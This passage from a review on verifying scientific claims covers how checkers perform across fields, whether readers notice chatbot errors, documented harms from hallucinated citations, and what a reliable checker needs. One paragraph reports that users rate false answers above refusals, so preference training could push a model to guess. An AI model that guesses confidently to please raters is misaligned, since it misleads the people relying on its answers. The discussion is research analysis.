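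Some biomedical labels only make sense where trials are the standard of evidence, so they can't be applied to a mathematical theorem, for example. In HealthFC, a dataset of health claims, "not enough information" means that no clinical trial has given conclusive evidence, according to *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024).

The harm from false medical claims is also easy to see. Wang, Ma and Ni cite research that linked false claims about COVID-19 to hospitalizations and deaths, and experiments in which people who saw misinformation about vaccines became less willing to get vaccinated. Governments already spend heavily on health research, so there was probably more money for checking biomedical claims than for checking claims about philosophy.

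### One checker, three claims

Suppose a checker works like VeriScore, with a judge model that sees only titles and snippets from a web search.

**Medicine.** SciFact contains the false claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol". A search would return trial abstracts and patient leaflets saying that statins lower cholesterol, so the judge should reject the claim. This is an easy case because one sentence is enough evidence and many large trials support it. However, SciFact attaches no evidence to the claim and labels it "not enough information". *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (Kumar, 2026) reports that GPT-4o rejected the claim and was marked wrong.

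A constructed example from materials science is the claim that PDOL, the battery electrolyte mentioned earlier, "has an ionic conductivity of 1 millisiemens per centimetre." The conductivity depends on the temperature, the added salt and how much of the starting liquid has turned into polymer, so a search might return several values, all correct for the samples measured. The judge might accept the claim because one snippet contains that number, even if the sample was much hotter than a battery should be. It might also reject a correct figure that appears only in a graph. To check the claim properly, someone would first have to add the missing conditions and then find a measurement made under them.

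**Philosophy.** A third claim, also constructed, is "Derrida believed that nothing exists outside of texts." This is a common misreading of a sentence usually translated as "there is nothing outside the text". Derrida later explained that he meant that nothing has meaning outside a context. Many web pages repeat the misreading, so the checker would probably find support for it. The evidence against it is Derrida's book and an argument about how to read the passage. Philosophical claims can be checked, since specialists can show that some readings are wrong. But the judge would have to weigh a specialist's argument against a popular summary, and VeriScore only checks whether the snippets support the claim.

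### What counts as evidence in other fields

Jansen and colleagues sorted their claims about materials by whether the result behind each one came from an experiment, a simulation, a theory or a combination of these. The distinction matters because a simulation can support the claim that a material should be stable without showing that anyone can make it.

They had a model write the claims from full papers because many detailed results do not appear in the abstract. This restricted which papers they could use. They started with about 24,000 and kept 4,200 after removing those that lacked a suitable licence, lacked source files that a program could read accurately, or were too long. A dataset built this way is weak evidence about papers behind a paywall, which may differ in subject and quality.

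The main task in Matter-of-Fact is predicting whether a result is feasible using only what researchers knew before the paper appeared. The best system, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on qualitative claims (78%) than on claims with numbers (63%). Jansen and colleagues also tested ordinary fact-checking, with no limit on dates. On that task, OpenAI's o4-mini reached 90% by searching excerpts from full papers and 96% when it had the source paper. These older models could judge materials claims well if they had the right text. *SFBench* (2026) criticizes the dataset for allowing only two verdicts, feasible or infeasible, when scientists are often unsure.

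In other cases, the evidence is a figure. When Ansari and colleagues removed the figures from the general-science part of M2-Verify and left only the captions, the F1 of the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 68% to 52%. In medicine, the same model lost only 2 points, but GPT-4o-mini lost 17, so these results do not show that figures matter less there.

Mathematics is different because the evidence for a theorem is its proof. An abstract can show that the authors believe they have proved something, but a reader has to follow the proof to know whether they did, or use a computer proof checker if someone has translated the proof into a form it can read. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (2026), a report on a competition in checking scientific claims, lists equations and crystal structures among the evidence that may require an expert. The competition covered only AI, language technology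 and medicine, and its organizers plan to add materials science and physics.

### Agreement by field in SciFactCheck

The table breaks down the factuality results of the SciFactCheck pilot by field. The last column compares VeriScore's verdicts with the annotators'.

| Field | Topics in the pilot | Annotators agreed | Kappa | VeriScore's kappa with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | Medicine | 85% | 0.57 | 0.32 |
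| Engineering | Materials science | 72% | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Physical sciences and mathematics | Language technology | 61% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Social and behavioural sciences | Psychology, sociology, political science | 69% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Arts and humanities | Philosophy | 73% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Agreement was highest in medicine, as one would expect if medical claims are the easiest to settle. But the fall in kappa from 0.57 in medicine to 0.06 in philosophy exaggerates the difference. The philosophy annotators agreed only 12 percentage points less often than the medical ones, and more often than those in language technology. Their kappa is low mainly because one label dominated. They agreed on all 14 claims about Frantz Fanon, a philosopher of colonialism, yet the published kappa for that topic is 0. They agreed least on specialist topics, such as causal role theories of functional explanation,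 where they gave the same verdict on 3 of 9 claims.

VeriScore, by contrast, agreed with annotators slightly better in materials science and language technology than in medicine, so these results give no reason to think it works best on medical claims. It clearly performed poorly in philosophy.

The pilot's field names suggest broader coverage than it had. Abu Ahmad and colleagues sensibly restricted most fields to topics their annotators would know, so the "physical sciences and mathematics" results include no physics, chemistry or mathematics. The filter for that field was supposed to select language technology, but about half of the ten topics concern computer vision, such as deepfake detection and video diffusion models. Two of the ten "medical" topics, polypropylene and PDOL electrolytes, belong to materials science. Annotators agreed on 21 of the 28 claims about these two materials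 (75%) and on 110 of the 126 claims about the other eight medical topics (87%). The 75% is close to the 72% in engineering, but 28 claims are too few to conclude much.

Each field had only two annotators, so one unusually strict person could also produce a low kappa. Results from other datasets suggest that the annotators and the wording of the claims affect agreement at least as much as the field does. In Matter-of-Fact, an expert with access to each source paper agreed with the labels at a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.39 between the SciFactCheck annotators in the same field. In SciVer, experts in computer science agreed on 94% of claims. Both datasets contain specific claims and supply the relevant evidence, while many SciFactCheck claims are vague.

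Results are not always better in medicine, either. When Ansari and colleagues asked pairs of experts to judge claims about figures without seeing the labels, the pairs agreed on 80% of the claims in general science but only 65% in medicine. Medical scans are hard to read, so medical claims can be hard to judge from images even if they look easy to judge from abstracts.

SciFactCheck's automatic scores also vary by field, with VeriScore highest in the life sciences and lowest in the humanities. Part of this gap comes from VeriScore's formula, which has a target of 19 supported claims and so favors paragraphs with more claims. Paragraphs averaged 21.9 claims in the life sciences and 16.9 in the humanities. If 65% of the claims were supported in both fields, VeriScore would still be about 0.70 for the life sciences and 0.61 for the humanities.

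The quality of the evidence also differs between fields. Facebook was VeriScore's top source for the humanities. Abu Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work that found Google results about as useful as PubMed for checking biomedical claims. They leave open whether this holds in other fields, and the Facebook result suggests it does not in philosophy. The one-year limit on search results also makes little sense for a subject whose main texts may be decades or centuries old.

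### Do biomedical results carry over?

Results do not always carry over from one biomedical dataset to another. Kumar trained four small models on SciFact. Their F1 scores, averaged over three labels, were between 86% and 88% on SciFact's test questions but only 32% to 44% on HealthVer. Much of the drop seems to come from a flaw in SciFact. Every claim labelled "not enough information" has an empty evidence field, so a model can learn to give that label whenever the field is empty, regardless of the claim. In HealthVer, claims with this label come with evidence that is relevant but inconclusive.

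HealthVer is also harder in general. GPT-4o, which Kumar did not train on either dataset, scored 86% on SciFact but 53% on HealthVer. Training on HealthVer instead worked well for Mistral-7B, which scored 65% on HealthVer and 69% on SciFact. Qwen2.5-3B, however, dropped from 54% on HealthVer to 38% on SciFact, so not every model benefited from the better training data.

ProClaim-eval offers the most direct evidence on other fields, because Ai and colleagues ran the same checkers on biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. The claims come from expert-maintained databases. In astronomy, for example, a claim may say that an object is a planet orbiting a particular star, and it counts as false if astronomers later found that the planet does not exist. All seven checkers in the table use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but differ in how they search and organize evidence. Each figure is the share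 of claims on which a checker agreed with the database. The biology column combines three sets of claims, weighted by size.

| Checker | Biology (531 claims) | Astronomy (102) | Nuclear physics (85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78% | 55% | 22% |
| Codex | 77% | 57% | 19% |
| ProClaim | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| ReAct | 72% | 55% | 18% |
| PaperQA2 | 72% | 69% | 19% |
| FIRE | 60% | 70% | 8% |
| OpenScholar | 41% | 3% | 2% |

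Someone who chose a checker by its biology score would have picked Claude Code. In astronomy, though, Claude Code did much worse than FIRE, which was second-worst in biology. The biology ranking predicted the nuclear physics ranking well (rank correlation 0.81) but did not predict the astronomy ranking (−0.09). A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Neither correlation is precise, because there were only seven checkers. FIRE's low biology score also comes mainly from one of the three sets, on which it scored 50%, compared with 73% and 75% on the other two.

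The checkers scored low in nuclear physics mostly because their searches failed to find evidence. Of the 85 claims, 77 are true, so a checker that accepted every claim would have scored 91%. But Ai and colleagues told every checker to reject a claim if a thorough search found no evidence for it. FIRE rejected at least 60 of the 77 true claims, and Claude Code gave no verdict on 65% of all 85 claims.

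Two features of the test made biology easier. The checkers could search PubMed for the biology claims but had to rely on Semantic Scholar, a general index of papers, for the rest. Ai and colleagues also filtered the astronomy and nuclear sets to remove claims that a model could answer from memory. They filtered one of the biology sets in the same way, and Claude Code still scored 82% on it, so this cannot explain the whole gap. Better search tools might explain most of it, which would itself be a reason not to trust results from the field with the best search tools.

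M2-Verify provides similar evidence for models that read figures. GPT-4o-mini ranked first of eight general-purpose models on medical claims but fifth on general science, and the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.41. Medical scores ranged only from 66% to 73%, while general science scores ranged from 42% to 68%. A developer who saw only the medical results would have thought the models nearly equal. However, Ansari and colleagues created the false medical claims using seven kinds of change, such as moving a tumour to a neighbouring part of the body, and the false general science claims using standard negation. The rankings may therefore differ more because of the type of false claim than because of the subject.

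### The case for biomedical tests

There are good reasons to keep testing mainly on medicine. False explanations about health can hurt readers most directly, since a patient can act on one the same day. A false claim about an alloy will usually be checked by an engineer and go through several physical tests before anyone relies on it. Experts' time is also expensive, and it seems reasonable to use it where errors do the most damage.

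A narrow test with reliable labels may also rank models better than a broad one with unreliable labels. If annotators in philosophy cannot agree on which claims are true, adding philosophy to a benchmark mostly adds noise, and the ranking could become less accurate even for people who want to use the models for philosophy.

M2-Verify gives this argument some support. Ansari and colleagues compared six models in eleven fields, including computer science, economics, mathematics and physics, using claims constructed the same way in each field. The same two models came first and second in all eleven, so rankings may change little between fields when researchers build the tests consistently. However, the gaps between these models were large, and models with closer scores might change places more often.

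Training on biomedical data can also work in other fields. Ai and colleagues trained a small component of ProClaim, which decides when the search has found enough evidence, only on SciFact-Open. On 40 astronomy claims, ProClaim agreed with the database 73% of the time with this component and 68% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the decision. On 40 nuclear claims, the figures were 50% and 48%. These differences amount to one or two claims, so they show only that the biomedical training did no obvious harm.

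The argument about harm is a convincing reason to test biomedicine first, but it does not justify using a medical error rate as an estimate for other fields. The results from astronomy and nuclear physics suggest that such estimates can be badly wrong. The argument about rankings is stronger for models that already have the right source than for systems that must find it, because search quality varies so much between fields.

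### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody has yet compared fields while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could write 400 claims in each of medicine, materials science, physics and philosophy, following the same instructions and making half the claims false. Five specialists would judge each claim in their field, so that no single annotator could determine the result. The researchers would then run about 20 checkers on all the claims twice, once with the checker's own search and once with the relevant passage supplied. With 400 claims per field, a checker's accuracy in each field would have a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

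The key comparison is between two rank correlations. One is between the rankings of checkers in medicine and in another field, and the other is between their rankings on two random halves of the medical claims. Both should use samples of 200 claims so that the comparison is fair. If the correlations are about equal, a medical test ranks checkers in the other field as well as it ranks them in medicine. If they are about equal only when the checkers are given the right passage, the difference comes from search. If they differ even then, judging evidence is a different skill in each field, and each field needs its own test.

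The same design would work for models that write explanations, but the specialists would have to judge new text from every model. Even the version for checkers would take 8,000 judgements, about four times as many as the SciFactCheck pilot collected on whether claims were worth checking.

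## Do readers notice the errors, and what harm has been recorded?

In experiments, non-specialists rate false answers from language models lower than true ones on average, but they still accept many of the false ones. Researchers know much less about what readers do next. Most of the experiments are about health, and very few test explanations of other sciences.

### Lay readers

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults 18 questions on subjects that included health, biology and physics, as well as law and finance. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance. For each question, the researchers had a model write a true answer and then a false one in a similar format, and no participant saw both. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate than the false ones. The average over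 all answers was 3.5, and half of them were false, so the false ones must have averaged about 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale, which means that participants did not, on the whole, reject them.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot answers about health problems. Five of the answers were wrong:

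| Wrong answer about | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with visual disturbance | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |

Overall, participants rejected the wrong answers 58% of the time and accepted them 23% of the time. They rejected the right answers 14% of the time. Denecke and Gabarron decided which answers were wrong without asking a clinician, and they did not randomize the order, so the differences between the five problems may not mean much.

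*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. When the model gave no explanation or sources, participants agreed with 78% of its wrong answers and 67% of its right ones, and they spent less time on the wrong ones. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so this doesn't show that wrong answers are generally more convincing than right ones. The result may still apply to ordinary use, because people often turn to a chatbot when they find a question difficult.

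In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated medical answers written by doctors or a model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors', and on average they rated the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

Readers also have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones in the same conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems. Some of them used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ to work out what might be wrong. These models, which are now old, suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on a list that doctors had drawn up. Of the conditions participants then named,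 39% were on the list. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants filtered out very few of the wrong ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with what people report about themselves. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they check its output, for example against other websites. Some of the difference may arise because participants in the experiments were mostly asked for a quick judgement. People may also check less often than they say.

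### Do experts do better?

There is less evidence on experts. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) cites a study in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with 55% accuracy, falling to 44% in complex clinical cases. Guessing would have scored 50% if half the answers contained errors. Students in the 2026 study mostly described errors that are easy to verify, such as references that do not exist. We would expect this whatever errors they met, because students can only report the hallucinations they notice.

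For science outside medicine, the most useful result is still from Martin-Boyle and colleagues. The ten scientists in their study mostly caught substantive errors but overlooked invented citations. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), experts judged summaries of machine-learning research, but the study measured how much they trusted the summaries, not whether they found mistakes.

Experts don't always use correct answers well, either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed patients only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

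None of these studies gave the same errors to both experts and lay readers. An experiment that did, using explanations from physics or materials science as well as medicine, would show how much training helps readers notice errors and whether it helps outside their own field.

### Warnings, hedges and sources

Chatbots often carry a disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fuller warning works better. All 500 participants read the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only a standard disclaimer, while the other four first read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards varied in whether they were specific to health and whether they explained why the risks arise.

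The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it further. But only participants who already understood AI better became more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the cards helped anyone find an error, and a warning that lowers trust in every answer equally also makes people doubt the correct ones.

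In the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. Tone made little difference, because participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when it hedged. This evidence is weak because the researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model. Hedging may work better than a disclaimer that appears under every answer, because it concerns one answer in particular.

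Explanations seem to be a poor safeguard. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely on a system more without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Sources look more promising, and Nahar and colleagues cite work in which sources helped people check answers. However, Onweller and colleagues found that the pages models cite often fail to support the sentence, so a source only helps if the reader opens it and compares it with the text.

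A model could also decline to answer when it is uncertain, but people dislike this. Participants in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues rated their satisfaction with false answers at about 3.0 out of 5, compared with 1.2 for an unexplained refusal. A short reason raised satisfaction with refusals to 1.9 when the system refused 2 of the 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused 4. Participants didn't take refusals as a sign that the system's other answers were more reliable. Developers often train models on users' preferences, so a preference for false answers over refusals could teach a model to guess.

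### Cases in policy and public health

In April 2026, South Africa's communications department published a draft national policy on AI. News24 reported that several of the academic papers the draft cited did not exist, according to Tech Labari's *South Africa’s Draft AI Policy Allegedly Contains AI Hallucinations*. Scroll.in reports that at least six of the 67 sources did not exist. The government withdrew the draft 17 days after publishing it (Bhattacharya, 2026, *Five Times AI Hallucinations Embarrassed Governments*). The minister, Solly Malatsi, called unverified AI citations the "most plausible explanation", so the use of AI is inferred and not confirmed. He promised consequences for the people responsible. The Next Web reported that the department would revise the policy but had given no date.

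This case shows that invented research can get through a government department's checks. The research may not have changed the policy, because someone could have added the references to support proposals the department had already chosen. The documented harm is the delay and embarrassment that followed the withdrawal.

Shao describes a clearer case of AI use, a legal declaration that cited nonexistent works because someone had not verified ChatGPT's output.

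A separate problem with search assistants is that people may read AI answers they didn't ask for. The source of an error is easy to establish, as it was for Google's summary about microscopic bees in computers. That story was unlikely to hurt anyone, but false health answers could. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) cites an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on pregnancy and baby care. An audit can show that such answers contain errors, but a different kind of study would be needed to find out whether parents followed them.

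*The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* mentions a ChatGPT user who went to hospital with bromism (bromide poisoning) after following advice on how to eat less salt. It is unclear whether hallucination was involved, because ChatGPT may have stated something false or the user may have misapplied something true. The second explanation is plausible, since *ReLay* (2026) cites research in which lay readers misinterpreted AI medical advice that experts had judged accurate.

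The most complete example comes from outside science. Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about fares for bereaved travellers, and the customer lost money as a result. Shao cites the legal case that followed, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

### From error to injury

The evidence gets thinner at each step between a false statement and an injury:

| Step | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
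| Error present | Tests of thousands of answers and audits of millions of references | Error rates for the questions people actually ask |
| Error believed | Several experiments, most with hundreds of participants | Errors that models make naturally, and science outside health |
| Error acted on | Choices in imaginary scenarios, and official texts that included invented sources | Observations of what readers do |
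| Injury or loss | Single cases, such as the bromide poisoning | Any estimate of how often it happens |

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 health answers are wrong. If readers accept 23% of the wrong ones, as in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, they believe 23 false answers. Neither that survey nor the other experiments report how often readers act on a false answer they believe, or how often doing so harms them.

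Warnings about harm are often predictions, without evidence that anyone was harmed. The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* quotes Nicholas Tiller, who tested chatbots' medical advice for *BMJ Open*, as saying that it would "more than likely" harm somebody who followed it. He based this prediction on the quality of the answers. Topaz and his colleagues, who found invented references in biomedical papers, worry about clinical guidelines because guidelines draw on review articles, where such references are more common. According to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they argue that a guideline citing a paper with invented references would rest on a compromised chain of evidence. To show harm, someone would have to find a recommendation that depended on an invented study and patients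 whose treatment changed because of it.

A doctor may also keep people from acting on a false answer they believe. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* reports that people who had diagnosed themselves with AI rarely sided with it when a doctor disagreed. Most asked for clarification or saw another doctor. This is reassuring only about people who see a doctor, and a false answer may do the most damage by persuading someone not to see one.

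The small number of recorded cases doesn't show that harm is rare. A patient who delays treatment because of a chatbot may never mention the chatbot, and the doctor may never ask.

### Is it a new kind of misinformation?

Shao argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation. Researchers usually explain human misinformation by what people know, believe or want. A language model can produce falsehoods that nobody intended or previously believed, and produce them faster than people can review its output. According to the University of Oxford, its researchers Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter go further and call hallucinations a direct threat to science.

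The lack of intent seems to be the weaker part of Shao's argument. Shao defines misinformation as anything that contradicts the best available evidence, which already includes honest mistakes. Scale is a better reason to treat hallucinations separately, but whether they make the public less informed depends on what people would have read instead. Shao acknowledges that human science communicators also have incentives to exaggerate. A chatbot that is wrong 10% of the time would still leave someone better informed if their usual sources are wrong 20% of the time and the errors are equally serious.

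Several experiments have compared chatbots with other sources. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, had UK residents research two of four topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and measured their belief in true and false statements about all four. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT, Google and no help at all. Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, counted the new arguments people could list after using a search engine or a chatbot. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) tested what people learned about nutrition from ChatGPT or Google. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared summaries by language models with ordinary web search in experiments with 10,462 participants. Bean and colleagues included a comparison group that could use any source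 they would normally use at home.

| Study | Topics | Result for chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Climate change, COVID-19, immigration, criminal justice | About the same gain as with search |
| Taylor and Richey | Vaccine safety, crime rates | Learned more than with no help, and about as much as with Google |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Debates such as school uniforms | No significant difference |
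| *Learning by Chatting?* | Nutrition | 57% could interpret a food label afterwards, against 95% with Google |
| Melumad and Yun | Various | Shallower knowledge than with web search |
| Bean and colleagues | Ten medical scenarios | No better at choosing what to do, and worse at naming conditions |

The study by Luettgau and colleagues is the best evidence for the optimistic view. Its 1,147 participants came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones about the topics they researched, compared with the topics they did not. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* slightly overstates the result when it describes the gains from chatbots and search as almost exactly equal. In the researchers' statistical model, the gain from doing research was 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. The data are therefore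 also consistent with chatbots being about a third less effective than search, or about 50% more effective. Luettgau and colleagues note that this interval encloses the range they had defined in advance as negligible. To establish that the two tools are equivalent, the interval would have to lie inside that range.

Chatbots did worse when people had to apply what they had learned. Participants in the nutrition study complained that ChatGPT gave them no real labels to practise on. According to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 people rated advice, without knowing where it came from, as less helpful and less trustworthy if its writer had used a language model instead of web search. Melumad suggests that people learn less when they don't have to do the work of searching, which would be true even if the chatbot never hallucinated.

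In the medical scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%. One reason was that users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

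The two positions can be reconciled. Chatbots seem to inform people about as well as search engines on widely discussed public questions, where the training text contains many good explanations. This finding is weak evidence about rare but serious errors, because they barely affect an average. The experiments also test individuals in a single session, so they cannot show what happens when thousands of people receive the same false answer or copy it into documents that others trust.

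None of the six studies compared chatbots with news articles, and most used models that companies have since replaced. Repeating the studies will also be difficult because, as Luettgau and colleagues point out, most search engines now offer AI summaries, so a group that uses ordinary search is no longer a group without AI.

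## What would a reliable checker of scientific claims need?

Readers miss many errors in models' explanations, so software that found them first would help. The easiest approach is to ask a language model whether a text is correct. Two datasets with known errors indicate roughly how well this works.

### Can models find scientific errors?

*ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 1,001 questions, each with a true answer and a false one with the error's position marked. It draws on highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A model altered each answer by reversing a statement or replacing a term, for example "DNA" with "RNA". Annotators kept an altered answer only if it was coherent, it was false and the error was marked in the right place. In the last batch, they kept just under 60%.

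Wang and colleagues then tested nine models without giving them any documents. The table shows the accuracy of three.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an answer contains an error | 67% | 71% | 67% |
| Say which of two versions is false | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| Locate a reversed statement | 66% | 61% | 69% |
| Locate a replaced term | 47% | 46% | 13% |
| Restore the original term | 28% | 24% | 16% |

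Guessing would score 50% on the first two tasks. All three models did worse at comparing two versions than at judging one alone, even though comparing should be easier because one of the two is certainly false. This is a problem for the many evaluations in which a model picks the better of two answers.

When the error was a replaced term, GPT-4o marked the wrong place more than half the time. When models marked the wrong place, 61% of the time they chose words unrelated to the error, often a technical term or a stock scientific phrase. The correction scores slightly understate the models' ability because correct synonyms counted as failures. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones probably do much better. The test also measures only what models can find from memory.

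*HalluPeer*, from September 2026, tests checkers that do have the evidence. It collects about 38,000 peer reviews of 12,000 machine-learning papers and uses a model to insert errors into them. The checker receives the paper, or passages from it, and looks for statements in the review that the paper does not support. The table gives results on reviews from one conference.

| | Finding false sentences (F1) | Judging whole reviews (accuracy) | Naming exaggeration (F1) |
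|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 58% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.70 | 63% | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on such errors | 0.91 | 90% | 0.87 |

The last column shows that untuned models are poor at explaining what is wrong with a sentence, which an editor needs to know to fix it. Each sentence had already been identified as wrong, and the model had to name the type of error. A model could therefore detect an exaggeration but label it "overgeneralization" instead of "hyperbole", so the column does not measure how much exaggeration untuned models overlook.

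Fine-tuning helped greatly, and the gains held up on real mistakes. In 1,161 authentic reviews, annotators found 20 errors that reviewers had made themselves. The fine-tuned model caught all 20, but it also raised false alarms on 22% of the reviews without errors, which is roughly 250 false alarms, or about 12 for every real error. This problem is less apparent on the constructed test because about half of its reviews contain errors, compared with fewer than 2% of the real ones. Some false alarms arose because a reviewer had quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the model flagged it as the reviewer's error.

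### The parts of a checker

Abu Ahmad and colleagues knew of no open-source framework that evaluates factuality against the scientific literature. They call for tools that use curated scholarly sources and for explicit, field-specific definitions of a checkable claim. The table lists the parts such a tool would need.

| Part | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A definition of a checkable claim for each field | Vague claims pass because some web page resembles them |
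| A curated collection of full papers, with tables and figures | The evidence is not in the abstract, or comes from Facebook |
| Dates, corrections and retractions | A superseded or withdrawn study counts as support |
| Rules for weighing studies | One passage that agrees outweighs ten that disagree |
| A verdict of "insufficient evidence" | The checker guesses, or treats a lack of evidence as proof of falsehood |
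| A link from each claim to a passage | Nobody can check the checker |
| Test sets with labels from experts | Developers do not know whether the checker works in a given field |

Consider the claim that people with a history of drinking alcohol have a lower risk of cancer, an example that Deng, Wang and Stevenson give in *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025). The evidence paired with it is a finding that drinkers had a lower risk of thyroid cancer. A checker that looks for one supporting passage, as FActScore and VeriScore do, might well accept the claim. A checker with all the parts would do the following:

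1. **Define the claim.** It does not say which cancers, how much alcohol or which comparison group. The checker reads it as a claim about cancer in general and records that reading.
2. **Search.** The checker looks through full papers for studies of alcohol and any kind of cancer. It finds the thyroid study and also large pooled studies of breast, liver and oesophageal cancer.
3. **Look up dates and status.** It removes retracted papers, applies corrections, and notes which pooled studies already include the older ones.
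4. **Weigh the studies.** Thyroid cancer is one fairly uncommon type. The pooled studies find a higher risk among drinkers for several cancers, and they cover more people and more of the claim.
5. **Give a verdict.** The evidence contradicts the claim. If the thyroid study had been all the checker found, the verdict would have been "insufficient evidence".
6. **Link to the passages.** The reader sees the sentences behind the verdict, along with the narrower claim that the thyroid study does support.

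Before anyone relied on this verdict, cancer researchers would label a few hundred similar claims so that the developer could measure how often the checker is right.

### Finding the evidence

Many checkers fail at the search stage. According to Deng and colleagues, the leading systems lost at least 15 F1 points when researchers tested them on SciFact-Open's 500,000 abstracts instead of SciFact's roughly 5,000. A larger collection has more papers that discuss a claim's topic without supporting or refuting the claim. PubMed is larger still, with more than 37 million publications.

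Deng and colleagues therefore tried ranking abstracts by how much they settle as well as by topic. One model scores how relevant an abstract is to the claim, and another estimates the probability that it supports or contradicts the claim. The combined score is

(relevance + probability of support + probability of contradiction) / 2

An abstract that is on topic but neither supports nor contradicts the claim therefore drops down the list. On SciFact-Open, the share of the known evidence that appeared in the top five results rose from 57% to 63%, but the share in the top ten hardly changed (71.1% to 71.3%). For a claim about a gene variant and Alzheimer's disease, one useful abstract rose from 302nd place to 27th. If the second model misreads abstracts, the method will push the wrong ones up.

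The right number of search results also varies by claim. SciFact-Open has 24 abstracts that bear on the claim that genes partly determine obesity, and none on the claim that the protein LRBA controls the expression of another protein, CTLA-4. A checker that always reads 24 abstracts will read many irrelevant ones for most claims, while one that always reads two will miss most of the evidence on obesity. Deng and colleagues suggest using the search results' relevance scores to estimate how well studied a claim is. Those scores averaged 0.74 for well-studied claims and 0.50 for claims without any evidence.

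A relevant paper may use broader or narrower terms than the claim. Deng and colleagues report that this happens in 44% of the annotated examples in SciFact-Open, for instance when one uses "cancer" and the other "thyroid cancer". In medicine, a checker could consult MeSH, a standard vocabulary that lists specific diseases under general ones. Fields without such a vocabulary would need another method.

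Full papers contain more evidence than abstracts but take longer to read. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) describes a system that checks citations by first comparing the claim with the cited paper's abstract, then turning to passages from the full text only if necessary. *SciClaims* (Ortega and Gómez-Pérez, 2025) combines claim extraction, search and verification in one system for biomedicine.

A checker also needs to know where in a paper a passage comes from. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o look for evidence in 22 papers relevant to one claim. Evidence in the introductions mostly came from other works the papers cited, while evidence in the results and conclusions was mostly the papers' own. This breakdown is approximate, because GPT-4o sometimes placed evidence in the wrong section or in one that did not exist. Still, a checker that quotes an introduction is usually relying on a second-hand report,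 and such reports are often wrong. A study that Deng and colleagues cite found that between 11% and 41% of references, depending on the field, did not support the statement they accompanied.

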